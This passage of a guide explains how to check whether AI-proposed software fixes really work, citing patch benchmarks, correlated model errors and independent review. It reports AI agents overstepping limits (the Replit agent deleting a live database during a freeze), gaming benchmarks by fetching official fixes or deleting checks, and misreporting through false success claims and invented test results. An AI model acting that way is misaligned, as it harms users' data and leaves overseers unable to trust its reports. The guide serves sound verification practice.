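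The corrected loop shortens "Samantha" to "Samanth". If the program needs to store longer names, the developer should also enlarge the array, which is safe once the loop is right.

### Questions to ask about a proposed fix

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* describes how experts review a patch. They work out the root cause from the crash report and the behaviour of the proof of concept, then judge whether the patch fixes that cause or only guards the place where the program crashed. According to the paper, this is usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities now waiting for repair. People with less expertise can still ask what caused the fault, why the change removes it, and what else could trigger it.

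A useful account of the cause is specific enough to check. A person can look up whether "the server has no value for this setting" is true, but "the service may be unstable" is too vague to check. The account should also explain why the fault appeared in some cases and not in others. If a function with a length limit wrote past the end of an array, "the name was too long" doesn't explain why the limit failed. An AI will readily supply a cause when asked, so someone needs to check its answer against the system itself. When Cai and colleagues asked models which tests exposed a bug, the models picked exactly the right tests for only 23% to 41% of the bugs, and they answered wrongly even for some bugs where their repairs passed.

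The explanation of the change should show how it addresses that cause. The larger array doesn't address it, because the loop still takes one step too many. "The error no longer appears" doesn't explain the change either, since it would also be true if the symptom had been suppressed or had disappeared by coincidence. Seeing a different repair for the same fault can make a weak explanation easier to spot, and Team Atlanta had some success with an AI that chose among several agents' patches.

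Asking what else could trigger the same fault is useful well beyond software. If a phone company has put a customer on the wrong tariff, a refund corrects one bill, but next month's bill will still be wrong. The customer should ask which tariff the account is on now and whether other lines on the account have the same error.

A fix may be worth applying even if nobody can answer these questions, for instance to get a service running again. In that case the problem should stay listed as open.

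## Testing the fix beyond the case that was reported

Reading a proposed fix can raise doubts about it, but only a test can show whether the problem is still there. The usual test is a confirmation test, in which someone applies the fix and repeats the exact case that failed. Ineffective fixes often pass because they may stop only the reported failure. A more useful procedure starts before anyone applies the advice and continues after the reported case works.

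In an invented example, a customer in New York makes a booking for May 3 on a website, but the page then shows May 2. The site stores the booking as midnight on May 3 in UTC, the world's reference time, and converts it to the customer's local time for display, which in New York is the evening of May 2. An AI tool suggests adding five hours to every time before the page displays it. The proper repair is to store the booking as a date without a time, so there is nothing to convert.

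### Before applying the advice

The first step in testing a fix is to reproduce the fault. For the booking site, this means opening the page with the time zone set to New York and seeing May 2. This shows that the test can detect the fault, though not what causes it. Benchmark developers insist on this step. Each security test in CVE-Bench, the benchmark whose tests had wrongly rejected some valid fixes, had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the official fix, as the benchmark's developer explains in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026). For AutoPatchBench, a benchmark released in April 2025, Meta excluded crashes it could not reproduce consistently. If nobody can reproduce a fault, its absence after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. AECL had this problem in 1985, when it modified the Therac-25's switches without having reproduced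 the overdose.

The next step is to write down what would count as solved, preferably before seeing any result, because afterwards it is tempting to settle for whatever improved. The description should state what ought to happen as well as what ought to stop. For example, "the page shows May 3 in every time zone" is much easier to test than "customers no longer complain".

Software maintainers do something similar when they turn a crash report into a permanent test. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) collects such tests for 209 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source projects. One bug crashed the programming language Python when a script passed the wrong kind of value to a function. The maintainers' test deliberately passes the wrong kind of value and checks that Python responds with a particular error. A patch that made Python ignore the mistake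 would stop the crash but fail the test. A written description can still be incomplete, since someone who thinks only about the booking page will leave out the confirmation email.

The last step is to keep a backup and record the starting state: the software version, the settings, how often the fault appears, and a few results that are currently right. The backup makes it possible to undo the fix, and rechecking those results later can reveal damage. The record helps only with things that someone thought to save.

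### One change, then the same case again

AI tools often suggest several changes in one answer. If the owner of the booking site clears the cache, installs an update and adds the five hours, and the date then comes out right, the owner can't tell which change fixed it. Making one change at a time solves this, though it is slower. Some repairs need several changes that work only in combination, and it makes sense to test those together. In an emergency, it may be reasonable to apply everything at once and find out later which changes mattered.

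After a fix, the tester should repeat the failing case with the same input, on the version that people will use. Yu and colleagues describe an AI patch for the compiler software LLVM that checked whether a number had grown too large for the space reserved for it. The rules of C++ let a compiler assume that this kind of overflow never happens, so it may delete the check to make the program faster. Such a patch could work in a developer's test version but have no effect in the released one.

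If the fault appears again, the fix has failed, but its absence is weaker evidence that the fix is right than it may seem. The best agent in *PatchBench*, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of the tasks but properly solved only 59.2%. A patch that stopped the crash was therefore about 61% likely to be right, hardly more than the agent's overall success rate. The test added so little because the agent had been given the crashing input and could keep revising its patch until the crash stopped.

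The next check is to undo the fix and run the case again. If the wrong date comes back, and disappears when the owner restores the fix, coincidence is unlikely. This can show that the change affects the symptom, but not that it removes the cause, because the five added hours would pass the check as easily as the proper repair. Undoing a fix can also be dangerous. Removing a security patch from a live server exposes it to attack again, so it is better to do this on a copy.

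### How many clean runs an intermittent fault needs

The steps so far assume that the fault appears every time. Suppose instead that it appears in a share *p* of trials, and that one trial does not affect the next. Even if the fix did nothing, *n* clean trials in a row will happen by luck with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a fault that appears in one trial out of ten hasn't been fixed, ten trials in a row will still come out clean 35% of the time. It takes 29 clean trials to bring that probability below 5%. For a fault that appears with probability *p* in each trial, the number needed is log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*), rounded up, which is roughly 3/*p* when the fault is rare.

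| How often the fault appears | Clean trials needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 trial in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |

The 5% is the chance that a useless fix will pass, which differs from the chance that a passing fix is useless. The second chance also depends on how many fixes fail. In the earlier example, 30 of an AI system's 100 fixes failed. If all 100 were for faults that appear in one trial out of ten, and the 30 failed fixes changed nothing, about 10 of the 30 would pass a ten-trial test, giving a false assurance rate of about 13%. With 29 trials, only one or two would pass, and the rate would be about 2%.

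This calculation can make people too confident in several ways. A fix may only reduce a fault, and if it halves the rate from 10% to 5%, 29 trials will still all be clean 23% of the time. The starting rate is usually a guess. Someone who saw the fault twice in 20 attempts can't rule out a true rate of 5%, and at that rate a useless fix also has a 23% chance of passing. Trials are often not independent either. If the fault appears only when a server is busy, 29 clean runs on a quiet Sunday are weak evidence that the fix works.

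Making the fault more frequent often takes less work than running hundreds of trials. Fritz Hager did this with the Therac-25 when he worked out that the operator had to type quickly to trigger the fault. If the right conditions raise a fault's frequency from one trial in ten to one in two, five clean trials are as good evidence of a fix as 29 at the original rate.

### Variants, other paths and normal use

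A fix that has passed the earlier tests resolves the reported case. The remaining tests check whether the same fault occurs in slightly different cases, whether anything else can cause it, and whether the fix broke anything that used to work. This table shows what they would find on the booking site.

| Test | Original site | Five hours added | Plain date stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, booking for May 3 (reported) | May 2 | May 3 | May 3 |
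| Chicago, booking for May 3 | May 2 | May 3 | May 3 |
| Chicago, booking for December 3 | December 2 | **December 2** | December 3 |
| Email confirming the New York booking | May 2 | **May 2** | May 3 |
| Message sent from New York at 9 p.m. on May 2 | 9 p.m., May 2 | **2 a.m., May 3** | 9 p.m., May 2 |

The Chicago bookings are variants of the reported case. Five hours is just enough there in summer but an hour short in winter, so a tester who tried only bookings in May would miss the error. The email tests another path, because a different part of the site converts its date. The message is an example of normal use, and its time was correct until the fix changed it.

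Variants work best when they stay close to the reported case. *PatchBench* generated its variants automatically, partly by altering the crashing input so that the program followed most of the same path before diverging. Ten minutes of this found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 from ten minutes of broader searching. If a fix survives such variants, that is good evidence that it works near the reported case, but much weaker evidence that it works further away.

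Other paths are harder to test because someone has to know they exist. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair JupyterHub, software that gives groups of people access to shared computing. Its protection against forged web requests had more than one exemption. According to *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, the model opened the right file but tightened the wrong exemption. Its fix passed all the existing tests but left open the exemption that attackers could use.

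Testing normal use means rerunning what worked before the fix and comparing the results. In *PatchBench*, this caught even more bad patches than the variants did. Of every 100 tasks, the best agent stopped the original crash in about 97, stopped the variants as well in 82, and also preserved normal behaviour in 59. In assimp, a library that loads 3D models, Claude Code's patch prevented an overflow but changed the number of faces in the loaded model.

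Wrong results in normal use can also show that a fix missed the cause. Eighteen of Codex's patches passed every other check and failed only when the researchers compared the program's output with that of a properly repaired version. They read all 18 patches and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

Someone with a new problem has no correctly fixed version to compare against. They can still compare results from before and after the fix, and ask for an explanation of every difference. A correct fix may change some results on purpose, so a difference is worth investigating but doesn't prove that the fix is wrong.

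Some bad fixes pass even all these tests together. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed everything in *PatchBench* still left part of the root cause in place. Meta found a much larger gap with older models. Around 60% of the models' attempts stopped the crash, but only 5% to 11% also passed ten minutes of testing with automatically generated inputs and a comparison with the developers' repair. Security experts read 44 patches that had passed the generated inputs and accepted 5. The automatic comparison had correctly rejected 32 of the 44, but it passed 7 bad patches along with the 5 good ones. These patches came from a basic tool that could change only functions listed in the crash's stack trace, so current agents should do considerably better.

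Long before language models wrote patches, researchers knew that a patch could pass every test and still be wrong. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) called a patch "plausible" if it produced correct outputs for every input in the test suite. The paper re-examined three repair programs, including GenProg, which had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs but had correctly fixed only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches was even plausible, because some of the acceptance tests checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error, whatever output it gave. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting part of the program. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined the candidate patches that two later programs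 searched through and found that wrong patches that pass every test typically outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude.

### The Northwestern study

When maintainers fix a bug, they often add tests for it, and researchers can run an AI's patch against those tests. Yu and colleagues did this with three repair tools running on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42%) failed the maintainers' new ones.

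*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, October 2026) reports a similar experiment with newer models. Shi and Xing also worked on the earlier study. The experiment used 112 past bugs from 84 projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust. Each patch had to build, stop the crash, and pass both the existing tests and the tests the maintainers wrote for the real fix.

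| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest model in the study, produced 101 patches that stopped the crash, but 33 of them failed the maintainers' tests. Nearly every patch passed the existing tests, so they were almost no help in spotting a bad fix.

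In Le and colleagues' figures, the share of crashes stopped rose by 12.5 percentage points between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.7, and the share of maintainers' tests passed rose by 17. This doesn't support their conclusion that models have improved much faster at stopping crashes than at passing the maintainers' tests. Among patches that stopped the crash, the share that failed the new tests fell from 44% to 33%. A third is still a lot, but the trend is encouraging, and Opus 4.7 is older than the model 1Password tested.

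The researchers in this study ran each crashing input ten times to catch intermittent faults. But by the calculation above, the chance of missing a fault in all ten runs is below 5% only if the fault appears in at least 26% of runs.

#### Two patches for PHP

Both studies use a bug in the programming language PHP to explain what the extra tests catch. PHP's `range()` function produces a list of values between two endpoints. PHP gives each type of value an internal number, and `range()` added the two endpoints' type numbers to decide whether both were text. Some other combinations of types had the same total, so PHP could read a decimal number as text and crash.

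The maintainers replaced the sum with a check on each endpoint. An AI-written patch kept the sum and, just before the point of the crash, added a check that reported an error if either endpoint was not text. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests.

However, PHP allows people to mix numbers and text in this function. `range(9.9, '0')` should count down from 9.9 in steps of one and return ten numbers. It does so with the maintainers' patch, and their new test checks for exactly those ten numbers. With the AI's patch, the same call produces an error. The title of the original bug report lists this call as the one that crashed PHP, so the person who reported it would have got an error message instead of a crash, but still not the ten numbers.

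The 33% includes patches like the PHP one, which blocked the unsafe step but broke a feature, so it can't be read as the share of patches that leave a security hole. Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,250 failures by cause. In 54%, the patch was in the right place but went against the program's documented behaviour. In 41%, it changed a different function from the one the maintainers had repaired, which the researchers took as a sign that it had missed the root cause.

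Le and colleagues write that a fix which stops the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying vulnerability. This is too strong as a general rule. Someone whose server is under attack might accept losing one way of calling `range()` for a week, as long as the bug stays listed as open.

#### Agents that found the answer

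In separate runs with looser safeguards, Le and colleagues found that some agents looked up the official fix instead of working one out. One agent with web access searched for the bug and fetched the maintainers' fix. Another saw a hint in the bug report that the problem had come up before, found the earlier repair in the project's history and reproduced it almost line for line. A third read a configuration file that gave the location of the official patch and made edits identical to it. The main experiments blocked all three routes.

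An agent that looks up the official repair has done a good job for someone who only wants a bug fixed, and a human developer would also search the project's history. But the lookup matters to a buyer who uses a benchmark score to judge how well the agent will fix new bugs, which have no official repair yet. Pogorelec suggests asking vendors whether the agent had access to the internet or the project's history during the tests.

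#### What the agent knew about building and testing

The score also depended on what the researchers told the agent. On the 25 bugs in C and C++, Sonnet 4 stopped 72% of the crashes without instructions for building the program and running its tests, and 92% with them. C and C++ projects have widely different build processes, and an agent has to build the program to check its own work. Go and Rust have standard commands for this, so the instructions made little difference there. The 20-point gain comes from five bugs in a single run, and the number of patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 7 to 9.

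For bugs in Go, giving the agent the failing case also did more to stop crashes than to pass the maintainers' tests. The researchers supplied a short, readable program that triggered the fault for each of the 62 bugs. The share of crashes stopped rose from 69% to 95%, while the share of maintainers' tests passed rose from 42% to 48%. For C and C++, where the failing case was usually a data file that is hard to interpret, supplying it made no difference to either share.

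Giving an AI the failing case and a way to run it makes sense because more of its fixes will work. But the person should withhold a few variants of that case and test the fix on them, because passing a test is much weaker evidence that the fix works once the AI has used that test to shape it.

### Tests that reject a valid fix

Bugs often have more than one correct fix, and a test written with one in mind may reject the others. Five of the 20 tests in CVE-Bench did this until its developer corrected them, which raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points. The models' ranking did not change, but some differences between OpenAI's models and the Laguna models became statistically significant.

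Claude Sonnet generated most of those tests from the security advisory, the original code and the official fix. The developer had planned to use the maintainers' own tests, but many of the official fixes came without any. *PatchEval*, a benchmark of 230 vulnerabilities, is closer to the Northwestern study in where its tests came from. *PatchEval* (2025) reports that its team revised the tests in July 2026 because some, adapted from the projects' own test suites, were too closely tied to particular patches.

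Researchers can screen benchmarks for tests that reject valid fixes. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR assumed that no patch rejected by the tests in SWE-bench Verified deserved acceptance, partly because people had already looked for such tests. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the maintainers' tests in their study may be too narrow. If correcting them raised Opus 4.7's score by 7 points, the top of the range in CVE-Bench, about a quarter of the patches that stopped the crash would still fail.

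The maintainers' tests also accept some patches that don't fix the underlying problem. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that had passed these tests and found that 172, or 10%, bypassed a safety check instead of fixing the reason it had failed. Some deleted the check.

When a fix fails a test, someone should find out what the test requires before rejecting the fix. The PHP test requires a result specified in the language's manual, so a patch that can't produce it is wrong. But a test that requires specific wording in an error message may reject a good fix. The person's original description of "solved" is useful here because they wrote it before they had any fix to defend.

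## Getting confirmation from a source other than the adviser

If an AI misdiagnoses a fault, the tests it writes for its own fix can contain the same mistake, so the fix may pass every test and still be wrong. Finding out whether the fix worked requires independent confirmation, meaning a check whose errors are not tied to those of the person or system that proposed the fix.

### What makes a check independent

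If the owner of the booking site asks the AI that suggested adding five hours whether its fix is right, it will probably say yes, because it still has only the owner's description of the fault and its earlier answer is in the conversation. The owner could instead check information the AI never had, such as the value the database stores for the booking. A different method also helps, such as opening the page with the time zone set to Chicago in December instead of rereading the code. The owner could also ask someone who has no incentive to call the problem solved, such as the customer who saw the wrong date, rather than a contractor who earns a fee for each closed ticket.

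These differences make the two checks less likely to share an error, so the second may reject a fix that the first wrongly passed. A different checker can still make the same mistake. The graders in the 1Password study mostly missed the counting error in the Copy Fail patches because they relied on a faulty official patch, and another model given that patch could easily have missed it too.

### How shared errors weaken a second opinion

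In the earlier example, 30 of an AI's 100 fixes fail, and a first check catches 20 of those failures. Suppose a second reviewer also misses a third of failed fixes, and neither rejects a working fix. The number of failures that get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones.

| Second reviewer | Failed fixes accepted | False assurance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12.5% |
| Errors independent of the first check | 3.3 | 4.5% |
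| Repeats the first verdict half the time | 6.7 | 8.7% |
| Always misses the same fixes | 10 | 12.5% |

The second reviewer is equally accurate in the last three rows, so a reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show how much it will add. The share of failed fixes that pass both checks is

*m*₁ × *m*₂|₁,

where *m*₁ is the share that the first check misses and *m*₂|₁ is the share of those misses that the second check misses too.

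In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system uses whichever output most of the programs agree on. Engineers once hoped that the programs' errors would be independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs that students at two universities wrote without communicating with each other. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than independent errors would explain.

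*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Across a million test inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. The specification required the smallest circle enclosing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent this.

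Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, more than half of the failures by single programs came from one very bad program, which two better ones could easily outvote. The vote still failed in nearly a third of the groups, on an average of about 416 inputs each, which suggests that at least two members of those groups had the same fault.

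Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With programs from a single model, that share fell below 30%.

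Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other. Random guessing among the wrong options would have produced 13% and 33%. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of the overlap may come from tempting wrong options that would fool people too.

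Polling several models can be less accurate than asking one good model, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote could only select the most common answer.

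Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among people. The comparison is rough because the figures for people come from other research. Unexpected events also raise the correlation, because they push every forecaster's error in the same direction.

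None of these studies measured second opinions on a repair, so they don't give a value of *m*₂|₁ for the formula. They do suggest that agreement among several AI systems is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent checks.

### Why an agent's report of success is not enough

An AI agent's report at the end of a task is even less independent than a second opinion, because the agent is describing its own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded any block of instructions that began with a comment, and every block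 did.

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from real sessions and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. A report can misdescribe work that succeeded, so this figure doesn't measure how many fixes failed. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, the user needed an average of 4.3 more messages to resolve it.

Sometimes an AI agent's report that it completed a task hardly changes the odds that it did. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested AI agents that control robots, Claude Code declared 94.6% of its tasks complete, and 26% of those declarations were false. The published rates imply that it completed about 70% of all its tasks and 74% of those it declared complete, so a declaration raised the probability that a task was complete by only 4 percentage points. For Codex, the figures are about 72% and 78%. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where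 agents pursued cases on behalf of patients, 32% of the clear claims of completion were false.

An AI agent's false claim to have checked everything can hide poor work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed every file missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

AI reviewers can be misled too. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had finished their tasks. Confident closing language made the models more likely to judge a task finished, whether or not it was. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no model scored above 0.65. Neither removing the closing message nor giving the models the full task specification solved the problem.

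#### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself.

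The agent was wrong about the rollback, claiming that a solvable problem had no solution. This is the reverse of false assurance, but it could have ended the search for a solution in the same way. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement about the database.

According to Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025), Lemkin also described more ordinary false assurance, saying the agent had hidden bugs with invented data, made up reports and misstated test results. These details come from his own account, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. That explanation deserves no more trust than the agent's other statements, because it came from the same source.

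Masad said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and was improving its rollback system. The separation protects the data even when the agent's report of what it did is wrong.

### Asking the same AI, a fresh session or a different model

Asking the same AI again takes seconds, and it already has the details of the problem. This can catch slips, but it often changes little. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a guided review of patches for 500 software problems fixed 8 that had failed the tests and broke 2 that had passed. Another 85 failed both before and after the review. In a comparison on 44 problems, where the reviewer was given the original conversation, 32 were solved after an ordinary review and 33 without one.

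A model tends to miss its own errors when it checks its answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had language models check answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and factual questions, and measured how much more often the accepted answers were right than the answers overall. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of a different model family. Some newer models already check themselves while they work, so asking them to check again may add little. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that all six models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each model was in general.

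The evidence is mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own mathematics, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been harder to find. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found no detectable reluctance among models to accept correct fixes to their own drafts. That result fits with the others if the difficulty is in noticing an error, since these models only had to accept a correction that someone else had found. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that self-checks help in some settings but are unstable in others, and suggests that a model may recognise shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent false statement.

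A fresh session starts without the earlier conversation, including the arguments that led to the fix. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under different conditions. This table shows the average results.

| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
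| One review in the same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Second review in the same session | 22.7% | 21.0% |

Review in a fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session on a score that combines the two columns, but its lead over a single review in the original session was small and could be due to chance. Song reported a clearer advantage in the first version of the paper. The revised version excludes one set of reviews whose records Song could not verify. Every kind of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors, so a clean report from a fresh session is still weak evidence that no errors remain.

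Judging by Lu and colleagues' results, a different model is a better choice, preferably one from another company. The reviewer should see the original problem and the change, but not the first AI's argument for it. Even if the two models agree, they may share an error, as the leaderboard results show. A disagreement gives someone a specific question to investigate.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written patches for the web framework Django, 55 of which were wrong despite passing a benchmark's tests. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. The strongest model at high effort rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches but accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one incoming patch in six is wrong, such a reviewer would lower the false assurance rate from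 about 17% to 9%, for about 12 cents a patch.

That is good value for 12 cents, but about half the problem remains. The true figure may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may require more than the problem report did. It could also be worse on new bugs, because the strongest model had probably seen many of the official fixes in training. In a separate test, it reproduced about two thirds of the distinctive lines in the official fixes from the problem reports alone. Shen and colleagues also build a tool that uses AI reviewers in this way.

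### Having several agents fix the same fault

Another option is to ask for several fixes and compare them. Team Atlanta tried this with the patches from its ten agent configurations. For each fault, the researchers collected three to ten patches that had passed the automatic checks and asked an AI (Copilot running GPT-5.3 Codex) to choose the one most likely to be right. They told it only that the patches had passed and might still be wrong.

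On faults where at least one candidate was wrong, the chosen patches were right more often than any single agent's at almost every group size, though with seven and eight candidates they only tied with the best agent's. Three candidates gave the best average result. One trial with eight did better by one patch, but the cost of generating candidates rises in proportion to their number, so Team Atlanta recommends three.

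Unlike a vote, this method can select a patch that only a minority of agents proposed. Suppose two agents enlarge a buffer and a third corrects the loop that overflows it. A vote would favour the larger buffer, but a reviewer who sees all three patches may notice that only the third addresses the cause of the overflow. Team Atlanta thinks the method works because of this contrast between patches.

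The selector can't help if every candidate is wrong, and its choice doesn't prove the selected candidate is right. The best number of candidates could differ for other agents or faults. A person can use the same idea outside software by asking three advisers separately for a diagnosis and then looking for an observation that would distinguish their answers.

### Running the system

Running the system can expose an error that everyone overlooked while reading. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) describes an agent's patch for Django that was supposed to make one option accept only True and False. The agent added a check for this and a test, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patched program still accepted 1. This mistake is easy to miss when reading the code, but anyone who entered 1 would notice it.

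Guo and colleagues gave six AI reviewers different kinds of evidence about patches. When shown only the changes, the smallest reviewer accepted all nine patches that had left out something necessary. Organised but unchecked notes about possible omissions made reviewers more likely to reject patches, including good ones. With the results of the official tests, five of the six got better at both rejecting bad patches and accepting good ones, and two judged all 122 patches correctly. The official tests also defined which patches were correct, so this result is an upper limit and not a realistic score.

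Someone with a new problem has no official tests, so the researchers had an AI write some and kept only those that failed before the patch. The resulting checker caught 76% of the bad patches but rejected 66% of the good ones, mostly when its tests were inconclusive and the AI reviewer had to decide. Running the system is therefore the better method, but it depends on a test that checks the right thing. The user may already have such a test in the case that originally failed, plus variants that were never shown to the AI that wrote the fix.

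An AI agent can see the result of its work and still misjudge it. In *RUIBench*, a fresh AI judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's from the same final images the agents had received. This analysis covered only 23 tasks, and the reported figures don't show how often the judge wrongly rejected a success.

1Password asked the companies whose models it had studied for advice. It reports that Anthropic recommended checking code by running it instead of only inspecting it, and keeping experts as the final reviewers given current model capabilities. Anthropic has an interest in how people explain its models' poor results, but Guo and colleagues' experiment supports the recommendation to run the code.

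### What a human expert adds

An expert can know things that aren't in the code or the prompt, such as why a hospital needs a feature or which customers depend on an odd behaviour. Experts also catch some bad fixes that pass tests. In *SecProbe* (2026), a human expert judged 8 of 100 security patches that had passed tests to be incomplete.

Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them the doubtful cases. *SecProbe* had GPT-5.6-Luna rate each patch twice from 0 to 100, without showing it the other rating. An expert reviewed the 41 of 353 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points and found 29 of them incomplete. Patches on which both ratings were wrong in the same way would not have reached the expert by this route, so a team should also send a random sample of the other patches.

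An expert who starts from the AI's explanation is less independent than one who starts from the fault, so it is better to give the expert the symptoms and the failing case and ask for a diagnosis before showing the AI's fix. This takes longer and may not be worthwhile for a routine fault. It matters most when the AI's explanation is persuasive and the result of the fix is hard to observe.

### What aviation and medical-device rules require

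US airline rules require someone other than the person who did critical maintenance to check it. Under 14 CFR 121.369, an airline must list the work that could endanger an aircraft if done badly or with the wrong parts, and a trained and authorised inspector must check each job on the list. Section 121.371 bars people from performing a required inspection of their own work. The airline also needs procedures to ensure that only the inspection unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both maintenance and inspection, can overrule an inspector.

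These rules deal with incentives and the tendency to overlook one's own mistakes. They do less to catch errors in shared information. For example, if the maintenance manual is wrong, the mechanic and the inspector may both follow it.

Medical-device rules put more weight on the result. Until February 2026, the US regulation 21 CFR 820.100 required manufacturers to verify or validate a corrective action to ensure that it was effective and did not harm the finished device. The FDA's current regulation adopts ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to review whether a corrective action worked and to verify that it has not made the device less safe or effective. Under both versions, manufacturers need more than a record that someone carried out the action. AECL would have had difficulty marking its 1985 change to the Therac-25's switches as complete under such a rule.

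The requirement to check effectiveness can be met without a second person, so the engineer who chose the fix may also choose how to measure its success. When an AI suggests the fix, it makes sense for someone other than the AI to decide what result would show that the problem is gone, and then to look for that result directly.

### When the second check becomes routine

Even when a rule requires a second person to check something, that check may not be independent. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of those checks, or 1%, were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second,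 for example by giving the answer before the second nurse had worked it out.

Where the policy required double checks, there was no significant link between checking and fewer errors. Few of these doses went without a full double check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Where checks were optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had fewer errors. People may pay more attention to a check they have decided to make, but nurses may also have chosen to check different kinds of doses. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they would have done better.

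AI reviewers can also give perfunctory approval. At low effort, the strongest model in Shen and colleagues' experiment gave its verdict on 18 of the 90 patches without producing any reasoning first. It passed all 18, and 6 of them were wrong. In a log that recorded only "reviewed and approved", those verdicts would look the same as careful ones.

An organisation can test its second check by occasionally submitting a fix it knows doesn't work, on a copy of the system where the fix can do no harm. If the reviewers, human or AI, approve it, their other approvals deserve less confidence. It also helps if the second reviewer records an answer before seeing the first one, as when a nurse calculates a dose separately.

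## Confirming that a fix holds in a live system: evidence from vulnerability management

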